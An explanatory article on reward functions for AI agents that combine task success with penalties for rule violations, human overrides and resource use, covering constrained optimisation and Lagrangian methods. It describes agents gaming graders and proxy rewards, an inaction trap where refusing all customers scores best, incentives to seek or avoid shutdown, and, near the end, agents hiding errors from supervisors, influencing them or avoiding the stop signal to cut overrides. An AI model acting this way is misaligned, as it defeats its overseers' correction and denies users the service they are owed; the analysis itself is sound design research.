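# Reward functions for AI agents that count task success, rule violations and human overrides

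## The reward function and its four terms

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have trained game players, robots and cars this way, and more recently language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a shop's order database. For many of these systems, scoring only task completion leaves too much out. A robot can finish its round after a human has pulled it out of a ditch, and a customer-service agent can pay a refund to a thief. Designers therefore often reward task completion and subtract points for broken rules, human interventions and wasted resources.

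### Agents, episodes and policies

The agent is the program that learns and decides, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses "episode" for a run with a natural end, such as a game of chess, and "return" for the sum of that run's rewards. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over very many episodes.

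"Policy" has two meanings here. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the behaviour an agent has learned, a mapping from situations to actions. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats it as the core of the agent because the policy alone is enough to determine what the agent does. In customer service, a policy is a company's written rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated airline and retail tasks for language agents, uses the word for the rule document that the agent receives. From here on, "policy" refers only to learned behaviour, and "rules" refers to a company's written policy.

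A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop, whose rules require it to check the customer's identity before paying a refund. If it skips the check, it completes the refund in 90% of episodes and commits one rule violation each time. If it does the check, it completes only 60%, because some genuine customers cannot find their details or give up. The percentages are illustrative, but the rule is based on one in the τ-bench retail rules, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints. That rule requires the agent to identify the user at the start of the conversation, by email or by name and zip code, even when the user has already supplied a user id.

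Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed refund and 0 otherwise, and that the untrained agent skips the check half the time. In 1,000 episodes, the 500 without a check earn about 450 points and the 500 with one earn about 300, for an average of 0.75 per episode. Skipping the check therefore earns 0.15 more than the average, and doing it earns 0.15 less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, calls this difference the advantage of an action. Many training algorithms raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the rest, so after enough rounds the agent stops checking, even though the reward doesn't score the check itself. *ADR-0024*, a design note for Microsoft's open-source agent governance toolkit, lists this among its reasons for adding penalties, because training can reward violations wherever they lead to more finished tasks.

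### The formula

The general form of a reward with penalties is

$$R = S - \lambda V - \mu H - \kappa C$$

S is task success, usually 1 or 0. V is the number of rule violations. H is the number of overrides, or times a human stopped, corrected or replaced one of the agent's actions. C is the amount of resources used, such as tool calls, time or money. The Greek letters are fixed penalty weights that the designer picks. Each term is a total for the whole episode, so R is the episode's return.

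None of this is new. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that earns +1 for each empty can it collects and might lose reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. Another example is a maze runner that loses 1 for every time step before it escapes. In a fuller version of the can-collecting example, the robot loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A rescue leaves the battery full, so without this penalty the robot would have no reason to go home and recharge.

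Three refund episodes, with C counted in tool calls, come out as follows.

| Episode | S | V | H | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check, pays the refund | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 − λ − 4κ |
| Does the check, customer cannot answer, no refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5κ |
| Does the check, enters the wrong amount, supervisor corrects it, customer gets the refund | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 − μ − 7κ |

With λ = 0.5, μ = 0.2 and κ = 0.01, the scores are 0.46, −0.05 and 0.73. Changing λ to 0.1 and μ to 0.5 gives 0.86, −0.05 and 0.43, so the episode with the violation now ranks first. The formula doesn't determine which set of weights is right. Fixed weights also have limits whatever their values, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals a sum of rewards can express.

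The middle episode scores worst under both sets, although the agent followed the rule. If that customer was an impostor, refusing was correct and S should have been 1, but a test that only checks whether a refund was paid would count the refusal as a failure.

Bonuses and cutoffs also affect the reward, not only the weights. Microsoft's *Agent Lightning Fast-Path* (2025), the draft specification for the training part of the same toolkit, has a similar reward. It gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, then subtracts 100, 50, 10 or 1 for each violation, depending on severity. It also adds 5 to any episode without violations, whether or not the agent succeeded. By default, then, an episode that crashes without breaking a rule scores 5 and a clean success scores 6. The draft also raises any score below −100 to −100. A successful episode with one critical violation scores −99, so a second critical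 violation lowers the score by only one more point.

### Who measures each term

The task success term, S, usually comes from a test. Coding agents are usually graded with unit tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the expected output. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one. In one of its tasks, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle, and the agent scores 1 only if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain two correct amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. When no mechanical test works, designers use a judge model, a second language model with grading instructions.

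All of these can reward the wrong thing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces. Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that agents can pass the tests with an incorrect repair on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. They warn that the accuracy of judge models varies by domain, and recommend pilot experiments before relying on one. The default success flag in Microsoft's draft is cruder, because it records whether the run finished without a fatal error rather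 than whether the customer got the right refund.

V needs its own measurement because a success test will miss many violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that under their reward, an agent can break the shop's rules by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score 1. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports real cases from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where none of the retail scoring criteria covers the order of authentication or the validity of a confirmation. An audit of 1,368 retail trials found three address changes made in a forbidden order. The researchers also saw two more made without prior confirmation, and all five changes earned full reward.

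To count rule violations, someone has to write a rule checker, which is a program that goes through the log of the agent's actions, or give the log to a judge model. Checkers have bugs like any other program. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) labelled violations in 300 τ-bench logs and then had the rules implemented a second time, independently. Comparing the two programs exposed a bug in the first, which matched actions to results by an id that most of the logs reuse, and so paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The paper also dropped two of its four composite rules because the wording was ambiguous. One of these concerned bookings through an airport the user "did not name", a phrase that seems clear but is hard for a program to apply.

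A checker can work as designed and still miss the purpose of the rule. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) notes that a lookup by name and zip code may match two customers, leaving the user's identity uncertain until they supply something that singles out one account. The refund agent would have performed its check and V would be 0, but the money could still go to the wrong person. Failures of the checker itself can also go unnoticed. In Microsoft's draft, some training environments have to query the system for recent violations after every step, and if that query fails, the environment records zero.

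H is counted from a log of human actions, such as a supervisor cancelling a refund or a safety driver grabbing the wheel. An override in which the human takes control of a robot or car is called a takeover. H is probably the least reliable of the four counts, because it depends on what people notice and bother to correct. If nobody reviews refunds at night, H is zero all night. A nervous supervisor will raise H by overriding an agent that was doing fine. The agent can also lower H by hiding an error from the supervisor, just as it can by avoiding the error.

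C is comparatively easy to measure, since a program can count tool calls or seconds, but designers can choose the wrong thing to count. A penalty per tool call doesn't account for how long each call takes or how long the customer waits. It also works against the violation penalty, because an identity check is an extra call, so every increase in κ makes skipping the check slightly more attractive.

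### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Each of these measurements is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The shop wants customers to receive the money they are due, but the test checks a database. Reward hacking is earning a high score on the proxy without doing what the designer intended. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball. The designer adds this bonus to speed up learning, since goals are rare and touches are frequent. But the agent can collect the bonus indefinitely by repeatedly touching the ball and stepping away, without ever trying to win the match. The training algorithm raises the probability of any behavior that scores well, so an agent can learn to do this without malice or cleverness.

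Penalties are often added to fix this problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps of a calculation because a judge model gives partial credit for them. To counter this, the judge flags loops, and a looping answer loses 0.3 if it also misses the exact solution. The reward cannot fall below zero, though, so a looping wrong answer that had earned 0.1 loses only 0.1.

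### Penalties and blocks, overrides and escalations

A penalty during training changes what the agent tends to do, while a block stops a particular action when the agent runs, whatever the agent's tendencies. For the refund agent, a block would be a payment tool that won't run until the identity check has returned a match. τ-bench enforces only some of its rules with blocks. Its tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but nothing stops an agent from charging for the wrong number of bags.

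The difference matters because an agent learns from a penalty only when it commits a violation. It has to try skipping the check and lose reward before training can make skipping rarer, and training may not eliminate it. When Microsoft (2026) announced its toolkit, it claimed that the training part "ensures zero policy violations" during training. The specification does not support so strong a claim, because it allows some violations to proceed with a warning and counts blocked attempts as violations too. Blocks can guarantee that a forbidden action never happens, but only if a program can check the rule beforehand, and an agent that learned nothing from being blocked will keep trying.

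The reward function should also distinguish overrides from escalations, in which the agent hands a decision to a human before acting. The τ-bench retail rules require a transfer to a human agent when a request falls outside what the agent can do, and forbid it otherwise. An agent that makes such a transfer is following the rules, so H should stay at 0. If the log recorded only "human involved", this agent would receive the same penalty μ as one whose wrong refund a supervisor had to reverse, and training would then make asking for help rarer. *Governance Best Practices*, an unsigned community guide and so a weak authority, recommends tracking how often a run triggers human review separately from how often humans reverse an action afterwards. The formula still does not specify the reward for a justified transfer. If S is 1 only when the agent issues the refund itself, a correct escalation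 scores no better than a failure.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove mathematically which policy earns the most reward under given weights, and the result holds for every agent that meets the assumptions. To find out whether training reaches that policy, they need controlled experiments that train the same model under different rewards and compare the results. For example, *RLVP* (2026) compares language agents rewarded only for outcomes with agents that also lose reward for violations along the way. If everything else is equal, the difference is due to the penalty, at least for those models and tasks.

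Tests of finished agents measure how often a system breaks rules or fails at its work under fixed conditions. They seldom show why, because the agent's training involved much more than one penalty and the tester may not know the reward function. Incident reports come from real use, and one well-documented report can show that a failure is possible. Incident reports don't give a failure rate, because uneventful runs go unreported.

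## What a weighted sum of penalties can and cannot require

If we ignore overrides and tool calls, the refund agent's average reward is 0.9 − λ when it skips the identity check, because it completes 90% of refunds and commits one violation per episode. When it does the check, its average reward is 0.6 regardless of λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.3, so the best policy skips the check in every episode when λ is below 0.3 and never skips it when λ is above 0.3. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 therefore lowers the agent's score without changing its best policy.

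The threshold is the number of completed refunds the agent gives up for each violation it avoids. Per 100 episodes, checking loses 30 completed refunds and avoids 100 violations, so the penalty for a violation must be more than 0.3 times the reward for a refund before checking earns more. Anything that changes those numbers moves the threshold. The check takes one extra tool call, so if the reward function subtracts κ per call, the threshold becomes 0.3 + κ. If the agent gets better at helping customers find their details and completes 80% of refunds with the check, the threshold drops to 0.1. If the rule checker logs only half of the violations, skipping earns 0.9 − 0.5λ and the threshold rises to 0.6. A designer who calculated 0.3 from the true completion rates and set λ to 0.4 for safety would then get an agent that always skips the check.

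A very large λ is a cautious choice only if the careful procedure never goes wrong. Suppose an agent doing the check accidentally breaks some other rule in 10% of episodes, for example by sending the money to the wrong card. Checking is then worth 0.6 − 0.1λ, which overtakes skipping at λ = 1/3 and reaches zero at λ = 6. An agent that turns every customer away earns exactly zero, so turning everyone away is the best policy once λ passes 6. This is the inaction trap, which researchers have also seen in training runs.

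The gap between the two thresholds depends on how competent the agent is. If accidents happen in 50% of episodes, checking is best only for λ between 0.6 and 1.2, and if they happen in more than two-thirds of episodes, no value of λ makes checking best. Agents make many of their mistakes early in training. A weight of 2 would suit a fully trained agent, but early in training it can teach the agent to refuse everyone, and the agent then gets no practice at checking.

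### Limits instead of prices

A shop manager is more likely to set a limit, such as violations in at most 10% of episodes, than to say how many refunds a violation is worth. The mathematical model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and one reward function. The constrained version has several reward functions. The agent maximizes the expected total of one of them while the expected totals of the others stay within limits. For the refund agent, that is

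$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V] \le 0.1$$

where π is the policy and 𝔼 is the average over episodes.

In the simple case without accidents, an agent that skips the check at random in a share p of episodes completes 0.6 + 0.3p of refunds and commits violations in a share p of episodes. The limit allows p = 0.1, so the agent can complete at most 0.63 of refunds. It uses the whole allowance because skipping the check more often completes more refunds.

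No fixed penalty weight λ makes this policy the only optimal one. With the penalty, the same agent earns 0.6 + (0.3 − λ)p. This is linear in p, so the agent does best by always skipping when λ is below 0.3 and never skipping when λ is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, every value of p earns 0.6, so an agent that breaks the rule in every episode scores as well as one that breaks it in 10% of them.

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains why this happens generally in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. For any single reward function, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. So if the right λ turned a constrained problem into an ordinary one, some deterministic policy would solve it. The refund agent has only two deterministic policies, and neither solves its problem. Always skipping the check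 breaks the limit, and always checking gives up refunds that the limit allows. The scalarization fallacy, as Szepesvári calls it, is to assume that maximizing the weighted sum at the right λ solves the constrained problem. The constrained solution is among the best policies at that λ, but so are infinitely many others. He compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks all three at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play stays safe once the opponent adapts.

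Few shops would want an agent that waives identity checks at random, and Szepesvári grants that randomizing raises problems of accountability and explanation. However, a problem with one constraint always has a best policy that randomizes in at most one state. Banning randomization altogether makes the problem harder to solve. Even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems.

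A limit on an average also permits some very bad episodes. An agent that commits ten violations in one conversation out of a hundred, and none in the rest, averages 0.1 violations per conversation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the violations so far to the state and reduces the reward once the total passes the limit. The agent can then adjust its behavior to the number of violations it has left, and the designer can limit the probability of a bad episode, or the average over the worst episodes, instead of the overall average.

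*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general form of the result about fixed weights. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and allows the goal to be any convex function of those frequencies. Such goals include constrained problems and pure exploration, where the agent should spread its visits as evenly as possible. For some of these goals, no fixed reward function has exactly the same set of best policies as the goal. As in the earlier proof about determinism, this is because every fixed reward has a deterministic best policy and some goals don't. The policy the designer wants may still be among those tied for best under a fixed reward, as the 0.63 mixture is.

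The reward in the paper's title changes during training. One algorithm trains the policy while another revises the reward in response. With suitable algorithms, the average of the resulting policies approaches the solution, and the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows the failure more clearly. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. From the middle it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or go back to the middle. The robot can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every choice, since it then spends a third of its time in each place.

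We can try to get this from a weighted sum by giving the robot a reward of 1 for each step in the middle and some fixed reward for each step in a region.

- If one region pays more than the other, the best policy never visits the cheaper one.
- If both pay the same amount below 1, the robot should return to the middle at every chance, which leaves only half its time for the two regions when they need two-thirds.
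- If both pay the same amount above 1, it should settle in one region and stay there.
- If both pay exactly 1, every step earns the same and the robot has nothing to learn from.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are usually the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning in general, and only part of their mathematical argument applies to agents.

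One example has a single unknown, a number x between 0 and π/2. The error on the task is cos x, and the amount of violation is sin x, which must be at most ε. The error falls as x rises, so the solution is the largest x the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, that gives x ≈ 0.52 and an error of about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty weight c means minimizing cos x + c sin x. This sum is concave (its graph bulges upward), so its minimum is always at an end of the range. For c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the error is 0 and the violation is 1. For c above 1, it is at x = 0, where the violation is 0 and the error is 1. At c = 1, the two ends tie with a score of 1, but the correct answer for ε = 0.5 scores about 1.37, so it is not a minimum there either.

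So this failure differs from the refund agent's. An agent can follow one procedure in some episodes and another in the rest, and its average success and violations lie on the straight line between those of the two procedures. That makes the trade-off between success and violations convex, which is why the 0.63 mixture at least ties for first place at λ = 0.3. In the cosine example, picking x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half would give an average violation of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5, well below 0.87, but half of the draws would have the maximum violation. Averaging makes no sense anyway for many requirements on a neural network, such as fitting in a phone's memory, because the model has to meet them every time it runs.

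If the shop doesn't let the refund agent randomize between procedures, the stronger failure occurs here too. Suppose the shop permits a third procedure, waiving the check on orders under $20, which completes 65% of refunds and breaks the rule in 25% of episodes. Of the three procedures, this one completes the most refunds within a 25% limit on violations. Under a penalty of λ, it earns 0.65 − 0.25λ. That beats always checking only when λ is below 0.2, but always skipping then earns more than 0.7, so no value of λ makes the third procedure the best choice.

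Ramirez and colleagues also object to the effort of finding a good weight when one exists. A penalty weight sets how much a violation counts relative to the other terms, but the resulting level of violations depends on the task, the model and those other terms. Designers therefore have to guess a weight, train the model, measure the violations and guess again. In one of the paper's examples, a network had to end up with at most half of its connections. Finding a weight that came within one percentage point of that limit took seven full training runs, whereas a method that worked with the limit directly could do it in a single run.

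The remaining argument is about accountability, and may be the most important one for a company that has to answer for its agent. If the requirement is "violations in at most 1% of episodes", anybody can check whether the agent meets it, and changing the limit to 5% is a visible decision. Lowering the penalty weight λ from 0.4 to 0.2 might allow the same increase in violations, but it looks like routine tuning.

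### The Lagrangian method

The usual alternative keeps the weighted sum and lets the training process find the weight. In the Lagrangian method, λ starts at zero and training alternates between two updates. The agent runs a batch of episodes and the rule checker measures v, the share with a violation. Then λ changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(v - 0.1)\bigr)$$

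where η is a small step size and 0.1 is the limit. The training algorithm next improves the policy on the reward S − λV with the new λ, and the cycle repeats. While the agent breaks the limit, violations get more expensive. While it stays under the limit, they get cheaper.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the refund agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. At λ = 0 it skips every check, so v = 1 and λ rises by 0.09. After four such rounds λ is 0.36, and the agent switches to checking. Now v = 0 and λ falls by 0.01 per round. When λ reaches 0.29, the agent skips checks for one round, which raises λ to 0.38, and nine rounds of checking bring it back to 0.29. This cycle then repeats, so in the long run the agent breaks the rule in 10% of episodes and completes 63% of refunds, exactly as the constrained problem requires.

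But no single policy in the sequence does this. Stopping the training leaves an agent that either always skips or always checks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the method behaves this way in general. If some policy meets the limits with room to spare and the measurements are unbiased, the actions taken over the whole run satisfy the limits in the long run with probability one, and the task reward comes close to the best possible. With η = 0.1, their bound on the refund agent's shortfall is about 0.04. There is no such guarantee for the policy at any particular moment.

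Their remedy is to treat λ as part of the state. The agent learns in training what to do at each of many values of λ, and λ keeps changing after the agent is deployed. For the refund agent, the rule checker would have to run permanently and, with the numbers above, every tenth batch would consist entirely of unchecked refunds. That satisfies the limit as written, so a shop that finds it unacceptable has probably set the wrong limit.

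A constraint doesn't remove the inaction trap either. Suppose again that checking leads to an accidental violation in 10% of episodes, and that the limit is 1%. The agent's best policy is to serve one customer in ten and refuse the rest, which completes 6% of refunds. The Lagrangian method would raise λ to about 6 and hold it there. If the agent broke the limit even by refusing every customer, λ would keep rising. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that the constraint may be impossible to meet.

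#### How well it works in practice

The same paper compares the two approaches on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class has to be at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, once as fixed penalty weights and once as step sizes for the Lagrangian method. None of the penalty weights gave 70%. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The Lagrangian method gave 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy with those, against 74% for the closest fixed weight. It took about 5% longer per run. The comparison slightly favors the Lagrangian method because, as the researchers acknowledge, a finer search might well have found a penalty weight between 1 and 2.15 that worked, but it does show that the step size is much easier to choose.

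Simple versions of the method can fail completely. On the cosine problem, the plain updates never settle. They need damping, which makes λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated past ones. With enough damping, the method found the correct solution at each limit tested.

Szepesvári attributes the swings to how fast λ is updated relative to the policy. He writes that nearly all published two-speed methods change λ slowly and the policy quickly. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, this made the policy jump between its extremes, as the refund agent does above. When he reversed the speeds, the policy converged, but he found the remaining oscillations worrying even in such a simple problem. He says it is still an open problem to prove fully that the reversed version works.

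On harder tasks, the problem is mostly delay. λ begins at zero, so the agent starts out learning as if the rule didn't exist, and it has to commit violations before λ can rise. By the time λ is high enough, the agent may be far over the limit. λ then stays high after the agent has corrected itself, which makes the agent too cautious. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on nine simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards or excessive speed, with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, finished training above the limit on four tasks, at 25.5, 25.8, 26.8 and 30.5. A damped version also finished above the limit on four tasks, and it earned less than a third of PPO-Lag's reward on all four navigation tasks.

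Their own method adds an extra correction whenever the agent is over the limit. The correction is gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on violations, to avoid overshooting. The method finished below 25 on all nine tasks, but its inventors ran these tests, with five training runs per task, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The evidence that ordinary Lagrangian training can miss its limit is stronger, because other researchers report the same oscillation.

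#### When a fixed penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position. Some quantities are only preferences, and a hard limit on them would be arbitrary. Fixed penalties are simple, work with any training software and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and the damping that stabilizes them adds more settings. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data.

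Advocates of constraints accept the point about preferences. They reply to the other points that a workable compromise still doesn't meet an absolute requirement, and that penalties generalize no better than constraints do. The second reply seems right but doesn't help the designer much. Under either method, a refund agent that met its 1% limit on simulated customers could exceed it on real ones, and the designer would find out only by measuring after training.

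This suggests treating the terms of the four-term reward differently. Nobody has a firm limit in mind for tool calls, so a fixed κ is fine. The identity check is a requirement, so it should be enforced with a constraint, or by blocking the payment if a program can verify the check before the payment goes out.

### Strict priority

Some designers want the agent never to trade safety for success, which is stricter than a limit. A fixed penalty can't guarantee this unless the task reward is capped. Suppose the refund agent earned the value of the order instead of 1 for each refund. Skipping the check would raise its task reward by 0.3 times that value on average, so with λ = 5 the agent would gain by skipping the check on every order worth more than about 17. It would check the small orders and not the large ones, which a thief would target.

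If the task reward has a cap and the problem has finitely many states and actions, some finite λ is always large enough, but it can be very large. If one procedure completes 70% of refunds with violations in 0.2% of episodes, and another completes 60% with violations in 0.1%, the safer one scores higher only when λ is above 100. The closer two procedures are in safety, the larger λ has to be, and the designer doesn't know in advance how close they will be.

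Lexicographic ordering avoids the weight. It ranks policies by their probability of a violation and uses task success only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives objectives of this kind from assumptions about preferences and illustrates them with an agent that can go left or right. In one state, left is safer and right gives more reward, so the agent goes left. In another, both are equally safe and right still gives more reward, so it goes right. The agent needs two numbers for each decision, and no single number can replace them.

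A weighted sum of penalties cannot give avoiding violations strict priority over completing refunds, because it has a property that economists call continuity. Take three outcomes for the refund agent, from best to worst: a refund without a violation, no refund and no violation, and a violation. If each outcome has a numerical value, a gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle one as long as the chance of the worst is small enough. Under strict priority, no such gamble is acceptable, however small that chance. Bowling and colleagues include continuity among the conditions a goal must meet for a sum of rewards to express it.

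*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) trains such an agent by removing every action that doesn't maximize the probability of staying safe, and letting the agent pursue its other goals with the remaining actions. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) defines a similar problem. The goal is to find the strategy with the best average payoff in the runs that stay safe, choosing only from the strategies with the highest probability of never reaching a bad state.

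Giving rule violations strict priority leaves task success with almost no influence, because success matters only when the probabilities of a violation are tied. If checking causes an accidental violation in one episode out of a million and refusing everyone causes none, refusing everyone ranks higher. A penalty creates this inaction trap only above a certain weight, but under strict priority inaction is the correct solution whenever doing nothing is perfectly safe. A learning agent also works with estimates, and two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so noise in the violation estimates would settle most decisions before success was considered. A designer can fix this by treating small differences as ties, but someone has to choose that tolerance, much like a penalty weight.

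Strict priority works better where the second goal is minor. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives the example of reaching a goal first and saving time second. Even then, an agent would make any number of extra tool calls for a tiny improvement in its chance of success.

### When a violation ends the episode

So far each penalty has been independent of the others. This no longer holds if a violation ends the episode, as it often does in robotics, because the agent then receives no further rewards or penalties.

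Suppose the refund agent is stuck with a difficult customer. Finishing the case would take 30 more tool calls, each with a penalty of 0.01, and has a 10% chance of success, so the expected reward for continuing is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. If a violation carries a penalty of 0.15 and ends the episode, the agent scores 0.05 higher by breaking the rule. It would have no such reason to break the rule if it could close the case itself without a penalty. The same arithmetic can give an agent a reason to seek shutdown when the expected reward for the rest of the episode is negative, and to avoid it when that reward is positive.

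Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, ran into a version of this while designing the reward for a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot has to walk across simulated lunar ground and bring its gripper to a given position and angle. They use a method called Constraints as Terminations, in which a violation cuts off future reward with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. In practice the training software multiplies the reward at each step by 1 − δ. If that reward contains a penalty for a quantity ψ, such as the power the joints use, the robot receives

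$$(1-\delta)(r^{+} - \lambda\psi)$$

where r⁺ is the task reward. The violation shrinks the penalty along with the reward. With r⁺ = 1 and λψ = 3, the step is worth −2 without a violation, −1 at δ = 0.5 and 0 at δ = 1. At that point the robot could use any amount of power for free. The two quantities also tend to rise together, because the violent movements that break the limits on joint torque and speed are the ones that use the most power.

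The paper concludes that penalties give the robot an incentive to break its constraints. But a violation in itself increases the robot's reward only if the total reward from the current step onward is negative. If the total is positive, a violation still lowers the robot's reward, though afterward using additional power reduces it by less than it should.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve the problem by making every term positive. The robot gains up to a fixed number of points for using little power, rather than losing points for using it. The bonus is given by exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a scaling constant unrelated to overrides. The total can then never be negative, and a violation can only reduce it. This follows from the algebra, so it holds for any agent trained this way. In simulation, the trained robot violated its soft limits for up to ten times less time than a robot trained without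 constraints, but that comparison tests the constraints as a whole and can't isolate the effect of turning penalties into bonuses.

Ending the reward has other side effects. Only the worst violation at each step determines δ, so a robot that is already far over its speed limit can often break a milder constraint without losing any more reward. For soft limits, the designers cap δ below 1 and expect some violations to remain, because the robot will still commit a small one when the gain is big enough. They reserve δ = 1 for falls, hard foot impacts and ground contact by any part other than the feet. When all rewards are positive, the robot also loses only what it would have earned after the violation, which isn't much near the end of an episode.

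### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A violation penalty is supposed to change which policy is best. Designers sometimes want the opposite, an extra reward that speeds up learning without changing the goal. Murphy's soccer player shows how this goes wrong, since the bonus for touching the ball became more attractive than winning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid it. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, and at each step pay the agent the potential of the new state minus that of the old one:

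$$F = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If later rewards count for less, Φ(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor.

Over an episode, the agent receives rewards of Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the last potential minus the first. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, this total is −Φ(s₀) for all policies that start in the same state, which shifts their scores equally without changing their ranking. A soccer-playing agent that earned 0.1 for reaching the ball would lose 0.1 on stepping away, so it couldn't accumulate reward by repeatedly returning to the ball.

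For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't make the refund agent follow the rule. If the state after a successful identity check has a potential of 0.2 and all other states have zero, the agent gains 0.2 when it completes the check and loses 0.2 when it moves on to the payment. Checking is still worth 0.6 and skipping 0.9, so the best policy skips the check. The early reward might lead the agent to try the check more often at first, but further training should remove this effect. A violation penalty does change the best policy, because the agent never gets the λ back.

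A potential can enforce a limit if it doesn't return to zero. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps a running balance of how well the agent has met its constraint and adds the change in a potential that depends on this balance to the reward. The intermediate terms cancel as before, but the term for the final balance remains, so an agent that ends up far over its limit receives a lower total reward. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity as soon as the balance is negative, aiming to meet the constraint with probability one. The potential allows the agent to go over the limit for a while and keeps the change in reward at each step bounded, which is necessary for the paper's proof of how quickly the agent learns.

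## What a penalty on overrides gives an agent reason to do

Designers subtract μ for each override so that the agent will need less correction, but an agent can also lower H by hiding its mistakes.

Suppose the refund agent gets 80% of its hard cases right. It can show its plan to a supervisor before paying, or pay without showing it. If it shows the plan, the supervisor spots every mistake and cancels the refund, so in 20% of cases the agent gets no reward and a penalty of μ. Its expected reward is then 0.8 − 0.2μ. If it pays without showing the plan, nobody overrides it, and it loses the reward for a wrong refund only when the grader (the test that sets S) catches the error. If the grader misses 90% of errors, the expected reward is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

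So the agent earns 0.18 more by paying without letting the supervisor look, even when μ = 0, and 0.38 more when μ = 1. Raising μ widens the gap because the penalty applies only when the agent lets the supervisor look. A better grader narrows the gap, but even a perfect one only makes the two options equal when μ = 0.

The result changes if a corrected case counts as a success because the customer eventually got the right refund. Showing the plan is then worth 1 − 0.2μ, which is more than 0.98 when μ is below 0.1. In general, showing the plan is worth more only if μ is smaller than the share of errors the grader catches, which is 10% here. A shop with a weak grader therefore has to keep the override penalty very small, and it has to know how weak the grader is.

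Counting corrected cases as successes also has a drawback. At μ = 0, showing the plan earns 1 however often the plan is wrong, so training stops rewarding accuracy and the supervisor ends up doing the agent's job. At μ = 0.05, an agent that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy gains only 0.005 per case. The same improvement gains 0.2 per case in a shop where the agent cannot avoid the supervisor, corrected cases earn nothing and μ is 1. The override penalty is a good incentive for accuracy in that shop because the agent has no way around the supervisor. A payment tool that won't run until the supervisor has seen the plan would enforce that condition.

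### Five ways to lower the count

An agent can reduce how often humans override it by making fewer errors, escalating more cases, hiding its errors, influencing the supervisor, or avoiding the stop signal. The designer wants fewer errors and a moderate amount of escalation.

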